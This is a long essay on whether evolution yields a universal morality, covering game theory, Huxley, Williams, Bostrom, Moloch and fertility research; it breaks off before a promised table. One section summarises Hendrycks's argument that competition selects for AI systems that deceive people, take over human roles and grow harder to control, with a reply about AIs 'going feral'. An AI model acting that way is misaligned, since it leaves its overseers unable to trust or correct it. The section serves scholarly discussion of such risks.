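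Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that some morals make everyone worse off. They cited the Indian norm against killing cows, which they blamed for overgrazing that starved both people and cattle, and bans on selling kidneys, which stop willing buyers and sellers from helping each other. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The one who had worked harder thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, and the other thought it fairer to divide them equally, so each favoured the division that paid them more.

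The philosopher David Wong accepted that cooperation is a central function of morality but doubted that it settles conflicts between values. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Wong doubted that there is always one correct answer to such a conflict and preferred pluralism to either strict universalism or extreme relativism.

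### Ever wider cooperation

The rules in these studies mostly govern life within a family or group. John Stewart and Robert Wright defend the broader claim that evolution keeps extending cooperation to larger groups. The biological background is well established. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) observes that genomes, cells, multicellular organisms, insect colonies and human societies are all based on cooperation, and that new levels of organisation cannot evolve without it.

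Stewart, an Australian evolutionary theorist, saw a trajectory in this. In *The Evolutionary Manifesto* (2008), he described cells joining into organisms, much as Turchin and Joslyn had, and followed the process through human bands, tribes, cities and nations. Cooperation is beneficial at each level but attracts free riders, so it stays small in scale until something can control them, as a government does when it taxes everyone to pay for a road. The next step would be a global cooperative society. He did not think this would happen by itself, and he called on people to recognise the trajectory and choose to advance it, which they could also decline to do.

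Wright reached a similar conclusion from human history. In *Nonzero* (2000), he argued that new technology keeps giving people ways to benefit from one another, and that they treat distant strangers better as they come to depend on them more. He liked to say that one reason he did not want to bomb the Japanese was that they had built his minivan. Writing, money and roads let people deal profitably with others they would never meet, and societies that used them tended to outgrow the rest.

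Both can point out that a traveller today can cross a continent of strangers in reasonable safety. But wider cooperation does not always mean that more people are treated well. In the Atlantic slave trade, shipowners, insurers, African rulers and American planters cooperated across three continents for centuries. Wright himself noted that conflict between groups is one of the main reasons people cooperate within them.

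### Answers from This View of Life

In 2018, the online magazine This View of Life asked researchers whether anything was universally moral, meaning either shared or binding. David Sloan Wilson, Mark Sloan and Michael Price introduced the replies in *Is There a Universal Morality?* and sorted seven of the essays under "maybe", three under "no" and five under "yes".

In TVOL's *Is There a Universal Morality*, Curry answered yes, writing that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon" (2018). Kurzban and Peter DeScioli answered no in *Moral Disagreement is Universal*. Massimo Pigliucci's answer was also listed under "no", but he took an intermediate position. He argued that human nature limits which kinds of behaviour are good for society and help people flourish, but does not determine them. Whitehouse's answer was listed under "maybe", although he had worked with Curry on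 the study of 60 societies.

According to the introduction, many of the contributors seemed to agree, despite their different labels, that morality's function is to increase the benefits of living together and that everyone deserves equal moral regard. The second idea does not follow from the first, because a group can cooperate very well while treating some people as inferior.

### Bees and Andromedans

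In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin held that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as that of humans. But he did not expect its conscience to be the same as a human's. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

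Recent work on animals supports the first part of Darwin's view. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, trace morality to parental care, which requires both an urge to help and some expectation of how the other party will behave. Adult marmosets, for example, readily share food that the young cannot yet get, and stop sharing it when the young could easily get it. They think the same mechanisms later came to support bonds between adults. In several primate species, an animal is more likely to come to another's aid after the other has groomed it. It is harder to establish whether the animal feels anything like an obligation. *Social interdependencies* deliberately uses a minimal definition of morality, and by that definition morality could be very common.

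The second part of Darwin's view counts against a common code. A honeybee colony needs its males only for mating, and the workers drive them out before winter, when they would eat stored honey and contribute nothing. A colony also has room for only one queen, so a young queen is a rival to her mother and sisters. Bees solve their problems of cooperation in ways that would be atrocities in a human family. A defender of Curry's theory could say that intelligent bees would rank loyalty to the group above loyalty to brothers. But then humans and bees would share only the rule "promote cooperation", which is too general to settle whether killing a brother is wrong.

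The philosopher Michael Ruse applied similar reasoning to extraterrestrials in his 1985 essay *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* He thought that intelligent social beings elsewhere might well have something like a moral sense, because helping relatives and returning favours could be advantageous there too. But he expected its content to depend on their biology, and he would not assume that human rules about sex applied to creatures that reproduce differently and have different feelings about it. A defender of universal morality could reply that the Andromedans share a deeper rule against harming others, and differ only in what harms them. That may be true, but it would need an argument that natural selection gives all such beings a general concern about harm, and the example of the bees suggests that it does not.

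### Why the same problem has many stable solutions

Even two species with identical biology could end up with different rules, because many different sets of rules can be stable. This follows from a result in game theory called the folk theorem. Roughly, if players expect to meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, any pattern of conduct can be stable if it gives each player more, on average, than he could guarantee himself when the others did their worst to him.

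In the weaver and farmer's game, each can guarantee himself at least 1 per round by always sending straw. Suppose the farmer always sends grain, the weaver sends cloth only every other round, and if either departs from this pattern, both send straw from then on. The weaver averages 4 and the farmer 1.5. The farmer is being exploited, but 1.5 is better than 1, so he does best to keep to the pattern as long as w is at least about 0.85. The same threat can sustain equal exchange, the opposite pattern in which the farmer exploits the weaver, and many arrangements in between. Raising w makes more of these patterns stable, so it does not lead the players to any particular one.

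Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended the point to larger groups in a 1992 paper whose title sums up the result, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a village expects everyone to wear a heavy iron collar, and each wearer loses 2 points a week to discomfort. Anyone without a collar loses 5 points when the neighbours punish them, and the neighbours also punish anyone who fails to join in the punishment. Each villager is then better off wearing a collar and helping to enforce the custom, although all of them would be better off without the custom. Once everyone complies, punishment is rarely needed, so the custom takes little effort to maintain. The same kind of punishment could sustain a rule against theft or a rule against eating a nutritious animal.

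Competition between groups can remove some of these customs. A village that spends its strength on iron collars may lose land or members to a village that doesn't. This is probably the best hope for anyone who expects cultures to converge. But such competition may not remove injustice, because it favours groups that do well as a whole. Honest exchange gives the weaver and farmer a combined 6 points a round, compared with 5.5 under the exploitative pattern. Two villages that differed in this way would be nearly equal in strength, so luck or a better harvest could decide which one prevailed.

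Real societies also seem to cooperate under rather different moral codes. *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* reports slightly more cooperation where people thought that those around them valued honour more. Thirteen societies are too few to show that honour was the cause, but the result does not fit the idea that cooperation requires the impersonal rules of a modern market.

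### What cooperators have in common, and whom they leave out

Selection allows many solutions, but not every possible rule. A group could not last if it expected its members to betray every partner at the first opportunity, and a species with helpless young could not survive if everyone were forbidden to feed them. Among beings who meet repeatedly and recognise each other, we should expect to find agreements, some memory of who has broken them, and some penalty for breaking them. The weaver's honest trade, the exploitative version and the village with the iron collars all have these features.

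The cooperation argument always assumes that the players need each other. If a weaver can take a farmer's land, he may gain more by taking it than by continuing to trade, and the farmer can't deter him by threatening to retaliate later if the farmer won't be around to do it. A very powerful agent might still learn the rules of partnership in case it meets an equal.

The seven cooperative values often do not protect outsiders. For respect for property, the instructions to Curry's coders required only that people not steal "from your group at least". The coders also counted favouring one's own group, and going to war to defend it, as forms of group loyalty. Alfano and colleagues found a Bedouin source for whom taking an enemy's cattle was an exploit to be proud of, and a report that people on the island of Wogeo laughed when their boys stole garden produce from another village and took the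 theft as proof of bravery. Slave raiders could show all seven values among themselves if they were brothers, stayed loyal, repaid their debts, fought bravely, obeyed their captain, divided the captives fairly and never took one another's share.

Similar limits probably apply to other species. Van Schaik and colleagues do not expect animals to judge the behaviour of those outside their group, except when individuals are moving between groups. In Prosocial World's *Universal morality is obscured by evolved morality* (2018), Diana Fleischman says she thinks there is a universal morality, concerned with the well-being of all sentient creatures, but that our evolved morality hides it from us because it rewards people who serve our group and punishes those who challenge the group.

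Wright would answer that trade turns outsiders into partners, and it often has. But trade can only do this for outsiders who have something to offer or can do damage if refused. Fleischman opens her essay with the Buddhist thought that every earthworm was once your mother. Someone who took that seriously would have a reason to be kind to earthworms that repeated games with them could not provide.

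## The view that unchecked selection destroys what we value

Natural selection leaves some creatures unprotected, and it can also favour cruelty when cruel animals leave more descendants. Some biologists and philosophers have concluded that evolution is at best indifferent to morality, and that anyone who cares about more than reproduction must restrain selection.

### T. H. Huxley and the cosmic process

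Thomas Henry Huxley defended this view at Oxford in 1893, fifty years before his grandson Julian defended evolutionary ethics in the same lecture series. The elder Huxley's lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, treated the struggle for existence as part of a "cosmic process" that runs through all of nature. He argued that humans had done well in that struggle partly through the cunning and ferocity they share with the ape and the tiger. These qualities became defects in an organised society, and many acts that once helped our ancestors survive are now crimes.

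Huxley had little doubt that moral feelings had evolved, but he argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

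Huxley concluded that society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it. In his view, ethics requires self-restraint instead of the self-assertion needed in the struggle for existence, and it aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He had some hope of success, since people had already turned a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog and might curb their own instincts too. But he expected the fight to last as long as the world. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that humanity might lose it.

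Huxley went too far when he said that virtue is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. He himself observed that wolves can hunt in packs only because they don't attack one another during the chase. But his argument requires only that selection sometimes favours what ethics condemns, and later biologists found many examples.

### Williams's harsher verdict

The American biologist George Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, collected dozens of these examples and thought Huxley had been too mild in accusing nature of moral indifference. Williams replied that indifference describes lightning but not a rattlesnake, which has weapons that serve to produce a victim. He described natural selection as a process for maximising short-sighted selfishness and called its results grossly immoral. He used the word as pacifists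 do when they call war immoral because of what it regularly does to people, even when nobody set out to do evil.

One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's research on langurs, monkeys that often live in groups of related females with one dominant male. Eventually a rival drives this male out and takes his place. The newcomer then tries to kill nursing infants. Nursing can prevent a female from ovulating, so he can father her next infant sooner if her current one dies. Her relatives may help her defend it. If they fail, she soon comes into heat and mates with the killer.

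The male gains only a little time by this, while the female loses an infant she has already done much to raise. But the behaviour spreads despite the females' losses if killers father slightly more offspring than other males do. A female's genes even benefit if her own sons kill infants when they take over other groups, because she will then have more grandchildren.

Competition between groups did not reassure Williams either. It favours some groups through the extinction of others, and he thought preferring it to competition between individuals was like preferring systematic genocide to random murder. The comparison seems too harsh for customs, since a village can give up its iron collars without anyone dying. But Williams noted that customs also spread simply because they are good at spreading. He was sure that cigarette smoking had spread through many populations faster than many sound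 public health practices.

Williams found some hope in what he called the stupidity of selection, its inability to take account of later consequences. The human hand owes much of its flexibility to ancestors who swung through trees, and people now use it to turn doorknobs. In the same way, people can use mental abilities that evolved for petty intrigue to see through propaganda, or to help strangers who will never return the help. But Hrdy (1988), in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, thought it very nearly impossible to rebel against this inheritance, and doubted that anyone could devise a widely acceptable moral system free of its influence.

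### Bostrom's attack on the Panglossian view

Huxley and Williams mostly judged what selection had already done, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom considered what it might do next. He challenged the belief that evolution, having produced consciousness, language and rising living standards, will keep producing good outcomes. He called this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

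Bostrom's first objection is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins, before any creature evolves that can think about its origins. Thinkers on the remaining planet would see an unbroken record of success, because no one evolved on the others to observe the failures. They would see the same record if success had been almost certain, so they can't tell from the record alone whether they were lucky.

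His second objection is that a trend may stop or turn bad even if it was inevitable until now. He illustrated this with two ways in which everything people care about might disappear, even without asteroids, wars or other sudden disasters, and even if life kept growing more complex.

In the first scenario, people have learned to upload minds by scanning a brain and running its mind on a computer. The uploads can copy themselves, and they begin to hire specialised programs for tasks they used to do in their own heads, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally paying an "executive-module" to run their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so over time they lose out to the others. The economy might end up as a vast trade between modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom thought a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as a biological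 one, so he did not object to machines replacing biological bodies. The catastrophe would be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose nearly everything they enjoy. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport helped our ancestors reproduce, at least indirectly. But in a future economy, the fittest worker might be one who did repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

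### Why the present may be a poor guide

These scenarios sound strange partly because people today are so far from maximising their fitness. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but very few men do. Bostrom described human nature as being in "evolutionary disequilibrium", because our desires evolved before reliable contraception and selection has not had time to change them. He thought that if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control, unless customs that encourage large families spread first. He cited the Hutterites, a religious community that opposed birth control and averaged nine children per woman.

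Slow reproduction also helps explain why average incomes have risen, because they can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. An upload could copy itself in moments, and the copy would already be an adult. If one upload and all its descendants copied themselves daily, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days. Settling space would not solve the problem for long. Even colonists spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain new resources at a rate that grew only with the square of the elapsed time, while an unrestrained population can keep doubling. Incomes would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run.

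Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who stay conscious and keep up activities they value for their own sake, as opposed to agents who do only what increases their fitness. Eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He considered even the second outcome a disaster, because fitness-maximisers would have used up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

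A rare type with a 5 per cent advantage can become the majority in 95 generations. That would take well over 2,000 years for people, but only about three months for uploads that copied themselves daily.

### Coordinated control as the only remedy

Eudaemonic agents might try to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Bostrom thought that careful error-checking could eliminate random copying mistakes, but people also change as they learn, and combinations of modules could have unforeseen effects. He added that some people alive today would happily give up all leisure to multiply themselves if they could. Prevention would fail without getting rid of these people or stopping society from changing.

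He therefore proposed changing which traits are fit. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support conscious minds, so that people would outsource a task only where the gain was large. He rejected the objection that this would help the weak and unfit, because a society's rules already help determine who is fit. Not every agent would have to be eudaemonic. Unconscious robots could be very useful to conscious beings as long as they did not take over the resources those beings lived on.

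Private generosity might not be enough to protect those beings. Powerful fitness-maximisers could steal from them or buy favourable laws, and the values of their descendants might drift. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might want conscious life to continue for ages, but each might spend her money on something else because she knows her own contribution would make almost no difference.

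A single country could not solve the problem either, because its tax would make it less productive than countries without one, and selection would then favor those countries. Bostrom concluded that if evolution is heading for one of these outcomes, only a singleton could prevent it, since a singleton has no outside rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. He also warned that it might become a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

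He considered one way eudaemonic agents might survive without planning for it. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance. In a general war for resources, some eudaemonic agents could then bargain their way onto the winning side, and their allies could not later betray them. But the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and they would have reached it through a destructive and dangerous war.

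Bostrom did not predict either scenario. He argued for agnosticism over confidence, writing that we have no strong reason to think either that selection will work against consciousness and enjoyment or that it won't. Read this way, most of his argument is hard to fault, because agents that leave fewer copies than their rivals become a smaller share of the population. It remains uncertain whether living a conscious, enjoyable life necessarily puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage.

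### Alexander and the sacrifice of one value after another

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) described a more general mechanism that doesn't require uploads. He named it after Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed their children. Competitors trying to get more of one thing find that they can do so by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the rest have to follow or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any more and all are worse off.

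Suppose 100 potters each work eight hours a day and then play music together for two. Customers spend a total of £1,000 a day on pots, and each potter's share is proportional to the hours they work. The table shows what happens as some of them give up music to work ten hours.

| Potters who have given up music | Daily income of a potter who still plays | Daily income of a potter who has stopped |
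|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.00 | – |
| 1 | £9.98 | £12.47 |
| 22 | £9.48 | £11.85 |
| 99 | £8.02 | £10.02 |
| 100 | – | £10.00 |

The first potter to stop playing music earns an extra £2.47 a day. If clay, rent and food cost each potter £9.50, then once 22 have stopped, the other 78 can no longer cover their costs. They must also stop or go out of business, however much they love music. In the end they all earn £10, as they did at the start, but nobody plays.

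The result depends on how much the potters can spare. If their costs were only £8, even the last one playing could afford to continue. In Alexander's account, four things hold the process back. One is spare resources of this kind, and another is physical limits, such as the potters' need to sleep. The third is that competitors sometimes have to serve human values to win, as when customers want good pots. The fourth is coordination, such as a rule that every workshop must close after eight hours.

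Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) had already argued that technology may remove physical limits, including the one that stops people from becoming Bostrom's mindless outsourcers. Sotala compared the possible winners to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put genetic material from a virus into test tubes with everything needed to copy it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. The material no longer had to infect a cell, and shorter strands took less time to copy, so it eventually lost more than four fifths of its length, including genes essential outside the laboratory. Sotala feared that machines without any concern for human life and property might win in much the same way.

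Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a power that would put human values first and could not be outcompeted, which is close to Bostrom's singleton. Some readers thought his account too gloomy. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish, say 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. That might be enough for the potters, who could each pay a few pence a day for an inspector to close the workshops on time. It would help less if potters from a town outside the inspector's reach sold to the same customers. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, considered Alexander's list of restraints incomplete. As the title implies, any theory of this kind has to explain why people still have so much music after thousands of years of competition.

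### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The three conditions for natural selection can hold for AI systems because the systems differ, developers build new ones by copying and modifying those that did well, and customers adopt some much more widely than others. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

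*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can have such a trait without any selfish motive. For example, an AI might do what engineers ask and help them design a more intelligent successor, but one that is harder for people to understand and control. If rival companies all give up some human control to compete, as in Alexander's mechanism, they may come to depend on AIs in ways that they can't reverse.

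The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that Hendrycks had used the wrong comparison. In their view, AI development is more like animal domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and have often chosen docile ones. Companies and customers could likewise choose obedient AIs, even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agreed that AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

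Their reply weakens the claim that selection among AIs must favour selfishness, but domestication does not always produce what people want. Pug breeders selected for flat faces because buyers liked them, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Customers can select only for what they notice and are willing to pay for. If an AI's deceptions are hard to detect, customers may choose AIs that merely seem honest.

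### Pleasure, love and curiosity evolved too

An optimist can answer all these writers by pointing out that selection produced the very things they want to protect. Pleasure, love and curiosity evolved under fierce competition, without a singleton, and they were useful. Pleasure leads animals to repeat what helped them, love keeps parents caring for children who are helpless for years, and curiosity leads animals to discover food and dangers before the need is urgent. The optimist may say that selection would have removed such feelings long ago if they only used resources without bringing any benefit.

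This is a good reply to anyone who thinks selection always works against what people value. Huxley would answer that greed and cruelty have the same origin, so the reply gives no reason to expect the good feelings to win. Bostrom answers more directly. He accepts that these feelings were adaptive but asks whether they will still be adaptive when conditions change. Eyes, for example, stopped being adaptive for cave fish.

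He also considered whether future agents might keep music and jokes as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and human art may partly serve a similar purpose. But many such displays attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. Advanced agents might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, much as a bank today asks for financial records and takes little notice of an expensive watch. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of property.

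The optimist's reply is probably stronger for some feelings than for others. Any agent in a changing world has to explore, so something that functions like curiosity will probably remain useful. It is much less clear that the agent has to enjoy exploring, or feel anything at all. If conscious experience is inseparable from flexible intelligence, Bostrom's mindless outsourcers could not outcompete conscious minds, because unconscious modules could not do all the same work. But if a module can explore just as well without feeling anything, the fact that selection once favored curiosity gives little reason to expect the feeling to survive. Parental love may be the most vulnerable of the three, because it evolved where young animals needed years of care, and a mind that reproduces by making adult copies of itself has no children to raise.

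## How closely human morality tracks reproductive fitness

If people valued evolution in itself, as Cannell claimed, they would presumably approve of whatever left the most descendants. His opponent in the comments on *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* gave a personal counterexample. The commenter intended never to have biological children and considered this a moral decision, although it was "just plain silly" from an evolutionary perspective. The commenter agreed that evolution produced morality, since moralities that were bad enough for fitness would have died out with their followers, but thought the result was only a "vague approximation" of a system for maximising fitness.

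A deliberate choice not to have children, made because the chooser thinks it right, is better evidence about morality than a low birth rate is. People might have few children through bad luck or lack of money and still think they ought to have more, just as a man can overeat while believing that he should diet. One person's view doesn't show much about humanity, but many moral traditions have honoured monks, nuns and others who give up having children.

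### Why selection produces rough substitutes

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the standard explanation for such behaviour. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection favours dispositions that worked well on average for an animal's ancestors, and the animal acts on the dispositions it inherits whether or not they suit its present situation. Tooby and Cosmides had already concluded in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that inherited dispositions still serve fitness only where present conditions resemble past ones.

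LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste as an example. If human taste adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because taste evolved when calories were scarce.

Someone might object that this confuses how a thing works with what it achieves. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it tries to win. But those instructions include estimating its chances of winning from positions nobody has seen before, so it can adapt to them. Taste buds don't estimate how food will affect the number of descendants a person has, which is why cheap sugar can taste good even when eating it doesn't increase that number.

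Humans can estimate such things, however, so why don't they use their intelligence to pursue fitness directly? In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined creatures that did. They would eat only because they had worked out that food was necessary for reproduction, and would have no interest in sex with contraception. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden, and would then kill herself.

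Yudkowsky argues that people have many desires, rather than a single desire for fitness, because of the order in which things evolved. Brains learned from rewards long before any animal could reason about distant results. An animal that ate sweet fruit in autumn stored fat, survived the winter, mated in spring and had young in summer. It couldn't foresee these results, but it didn't need to, because the fruit tasted good. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. This required far less change to the brain than replacing every desire with one for fitness. Such a desire would also have been of little use to people who knew nothing about genes. Evolution therefore left people with what Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire", which include love for their children, a wish for status, and pleasure in music and learning.

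This argument is about what was likely to happen, and it doesn't measure how far human desires have diverged from fitness. (Yudkowsky himself thought that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that cared only about fitness.) But it makes sense of moral attitudes that would otherwise be puzzling. Most people admire a couple who adopt an unrelated orphan and love her as their own, although the couple spend years raising a child who doesn't carry their genes. Parental love evolved because it usually went to the parents' own offspring, but it doesn't depend on the child being genetically related to them.

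Culture can widen the gap between morality and reproductive fitness because it changes much faster than genes do. A useful gene can take thousands of years to become common, whereas the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960. Researchers call this delay "adaptive lag", and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists it among several competing explanations for small families. Customs can also spread through converts, as priestly celibacy does, even if their followers have few children or none.

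### When contraception helps

When contraception came up in the 2011 discussion as an example of people ignoring their genetic interests, Tyler called it a popular myth that using contraception is silly from a genetic perspective. He argued that condoms protect people from disease, and that a man who wants to have children with a particular woman may do best to use one at first. If he refuses, she may leave him and tell her friends why, while safe sex may begin a relationship that leads to several children. Someone else added that an unplanned pregnancy may end in abortion, and that people with fewer children find it easier to get rich, which could help their descendants.

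Biologists would accept the general point. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. For example, a woman who has eight children but can feed them so poorly that only two grow up raises fewer than a woman who has five and sees three grow up. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of a similar trade-off among Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, drawn from church registers that let researchers count each woman's grandchildren.

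Tyler's opponents answered with harder cases, such as men who have vasectomies and couples who use contraception because they never want children. A man who waits until he can support a family may end up with more descendants than one who doesn't, but a man who is sterilised before he has any children will normally have no descendants, however rich or healthy he becomes.

Tyler agreed that some couples plan never to have children. He claimed only that contraception sometimes serves fitness, and he rightly treated its average effect as a separate question. But the original objection holds if even one kind of considered choice clearly reduces fitness, and lifelong childlessness seems to be such a choice.

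### Helping relatives instead

Someone without children can still pass on copies of her genes by helping relatives reproduce. Biologists therefore use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on relatives who carry the same genes. The National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003) gives the example of an animal that calls when it sees a predator. The call puts the caller in danger but may save relatives that carry the gene for calling.

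Humans must help relatives a great deal to make up genetically for having fewer children of their own. A woman's child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting any particular rare gene of hers, while her full sister's child has a one-in-four chance of carrying a copy. If she gives up having two children, her help must therefore result in four additional nieces and nephews, not counting those her sister would have raised anyway.

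Helping relatives might have made up for having no children, in terms of reproductive fitness, when many children died young and an aunt's help with food could save them. This is much harder in a rich country, where nearly all children survive. An aunt who pays for her nephew's violin lessons may make him happier, but she hardly affects his chance of growing up. She could offer free childcare to encourage her sister to have more children, but four extra children would be a lot to ask. So helping relatives may explain some childlessness, especially in the past, but it can't explain most of it today.

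### Do richer people have more children?

Individual choices don't show how far whole populations depart from maximising fitness, so researchers have often compared wealth with family size. People trying to leave as many descendants as possible would presumably use extra money to raise more children. In the past, richer people did have larger families. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* cites about 15,000 wills left by English men between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, in which the richest men had nearly twice as many surviving children as the poorest. After industrialisation, the relationship generally reversed.

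Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence that people in modern urban societies who had more wealth, success or measured ability tended to have fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. The exceptions to this pattern were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining noted that sociobiologists most often cited these same people as support for their theory. Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, described social success and number of children in the most advanced economies as unrelated rather than negatively related.

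Newer research makes the pattern less clear. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2023) uses Swedish administrative records to add up people's incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. In every cohort of men born from 1940 to 1970, those with higher incomes had more children. Among women, those with higher incomes had fewer children in the older cohorts, but this gradually reversed in later ones. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk speculates that this pattern will appear in more and more countries.

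Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* finds that women with higher incomes had fewer children, but suggests this is partly because women earn less when they have a baby. Among white women in the study, those with more accumulated wealth had more children.

Vining's evidence is therefore weaker than it once looked. But even if the rich have more children everywhere, they may not be maximising their fitness. A millionaire with three children has more than a shop assistant with two, but could easily afford to raise ten.

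### Four generations in Sweden

Tyler's side could still argue that small families increase reproductive fitness in the long run. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have made this argument. Modern economies reward long education, so parents with two children can give each of them a better start than parents with six. If wealth then passes down the generations, the smaller family might eventually have more descendants.

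Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used official registers to follow nearly all of them, and their registered descendants, until the end of 2009. Including the parents of the original babies, the data covered four generations in detail.

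Small families brought social success. People from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, and they were much less likely to go to university. The advantage of a small family was greater when the parents already had high status. It weakened over time but still affected the parents' great-grandchildren.

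But these advantages did not lead to more descendants. Later generations from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and did not have more children. Goodman and her colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the original group. They calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on), and added up the results.

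Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children, and each extra child added about the same amount even in the largest families. If moderately small families were best in the long run, fitness should have peaked at some middle number. Some increase is built into the measure, because more children usually means more grandchildren, but the line would have flattened if children from large families had been much less successful at reproducing. The best number of children for fitness was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

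Goodman and colleagues followed people from only one part of Sweden, had no genetic data, and assumed that the birth and death rates of 2009 would continue. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had no famine in this period, so the study could not show whether wealth protects a family line in a disaster. The theory that small families eventually leave more descendants could therefore still be right, because one terrible year can outweigh many good ones. But someone who defends the theory this way needs to show that such disasters are common enough, and that money helps enough when they happen.

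The results better fit an explanation from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He suggested that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children because these used to lead to more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, parents can keep spending more on each child's education, and they have fewer children so that they can afford it. On this account, ambition for one's children is another of Yudkowsky's shards.

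### Is selection closing the gap?

The United Nations estimated that at 2024 birth rates, women worldwide would have about 2.25 children each, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run without immigration. Europe's rate was about 1.4, and South Korea reported 0.75.

Selection should eventually push the other way if people who want more children pass this tendency on. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) collects estimates of the heritability of fertility, which is the share of variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. In countries where birth rates have already fallen, most studies of twins and families put it between 0.2 and 0.4. It was apparently close to zero in earlier populations, where people had little control over family size and an inherited wish for more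 or fewer children would have made little difference.

Their model relies on the fact that large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. Suppose three women have no children, two children and four children. The women average two children each, but the six children come from families with an average size of 3⅓. If *f* is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that a child comes from, and *h*² is heritability, then fertility changes in each generation by

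*h*²(θ − *f*).

Collins and Page assumed a Poisson distribution, in which θ is always one more than *f*. They set *h*² at 0.3, so selection alone would add 0.3 children per woman every thirty-year generation. At that rate, a country averaging 1.4 children per woman would return to 2.1 in about 70 years.

They then added this effect to the United Nations' forecasting method. The table shows the average number of children per woman that each version predicted for the end of this century.

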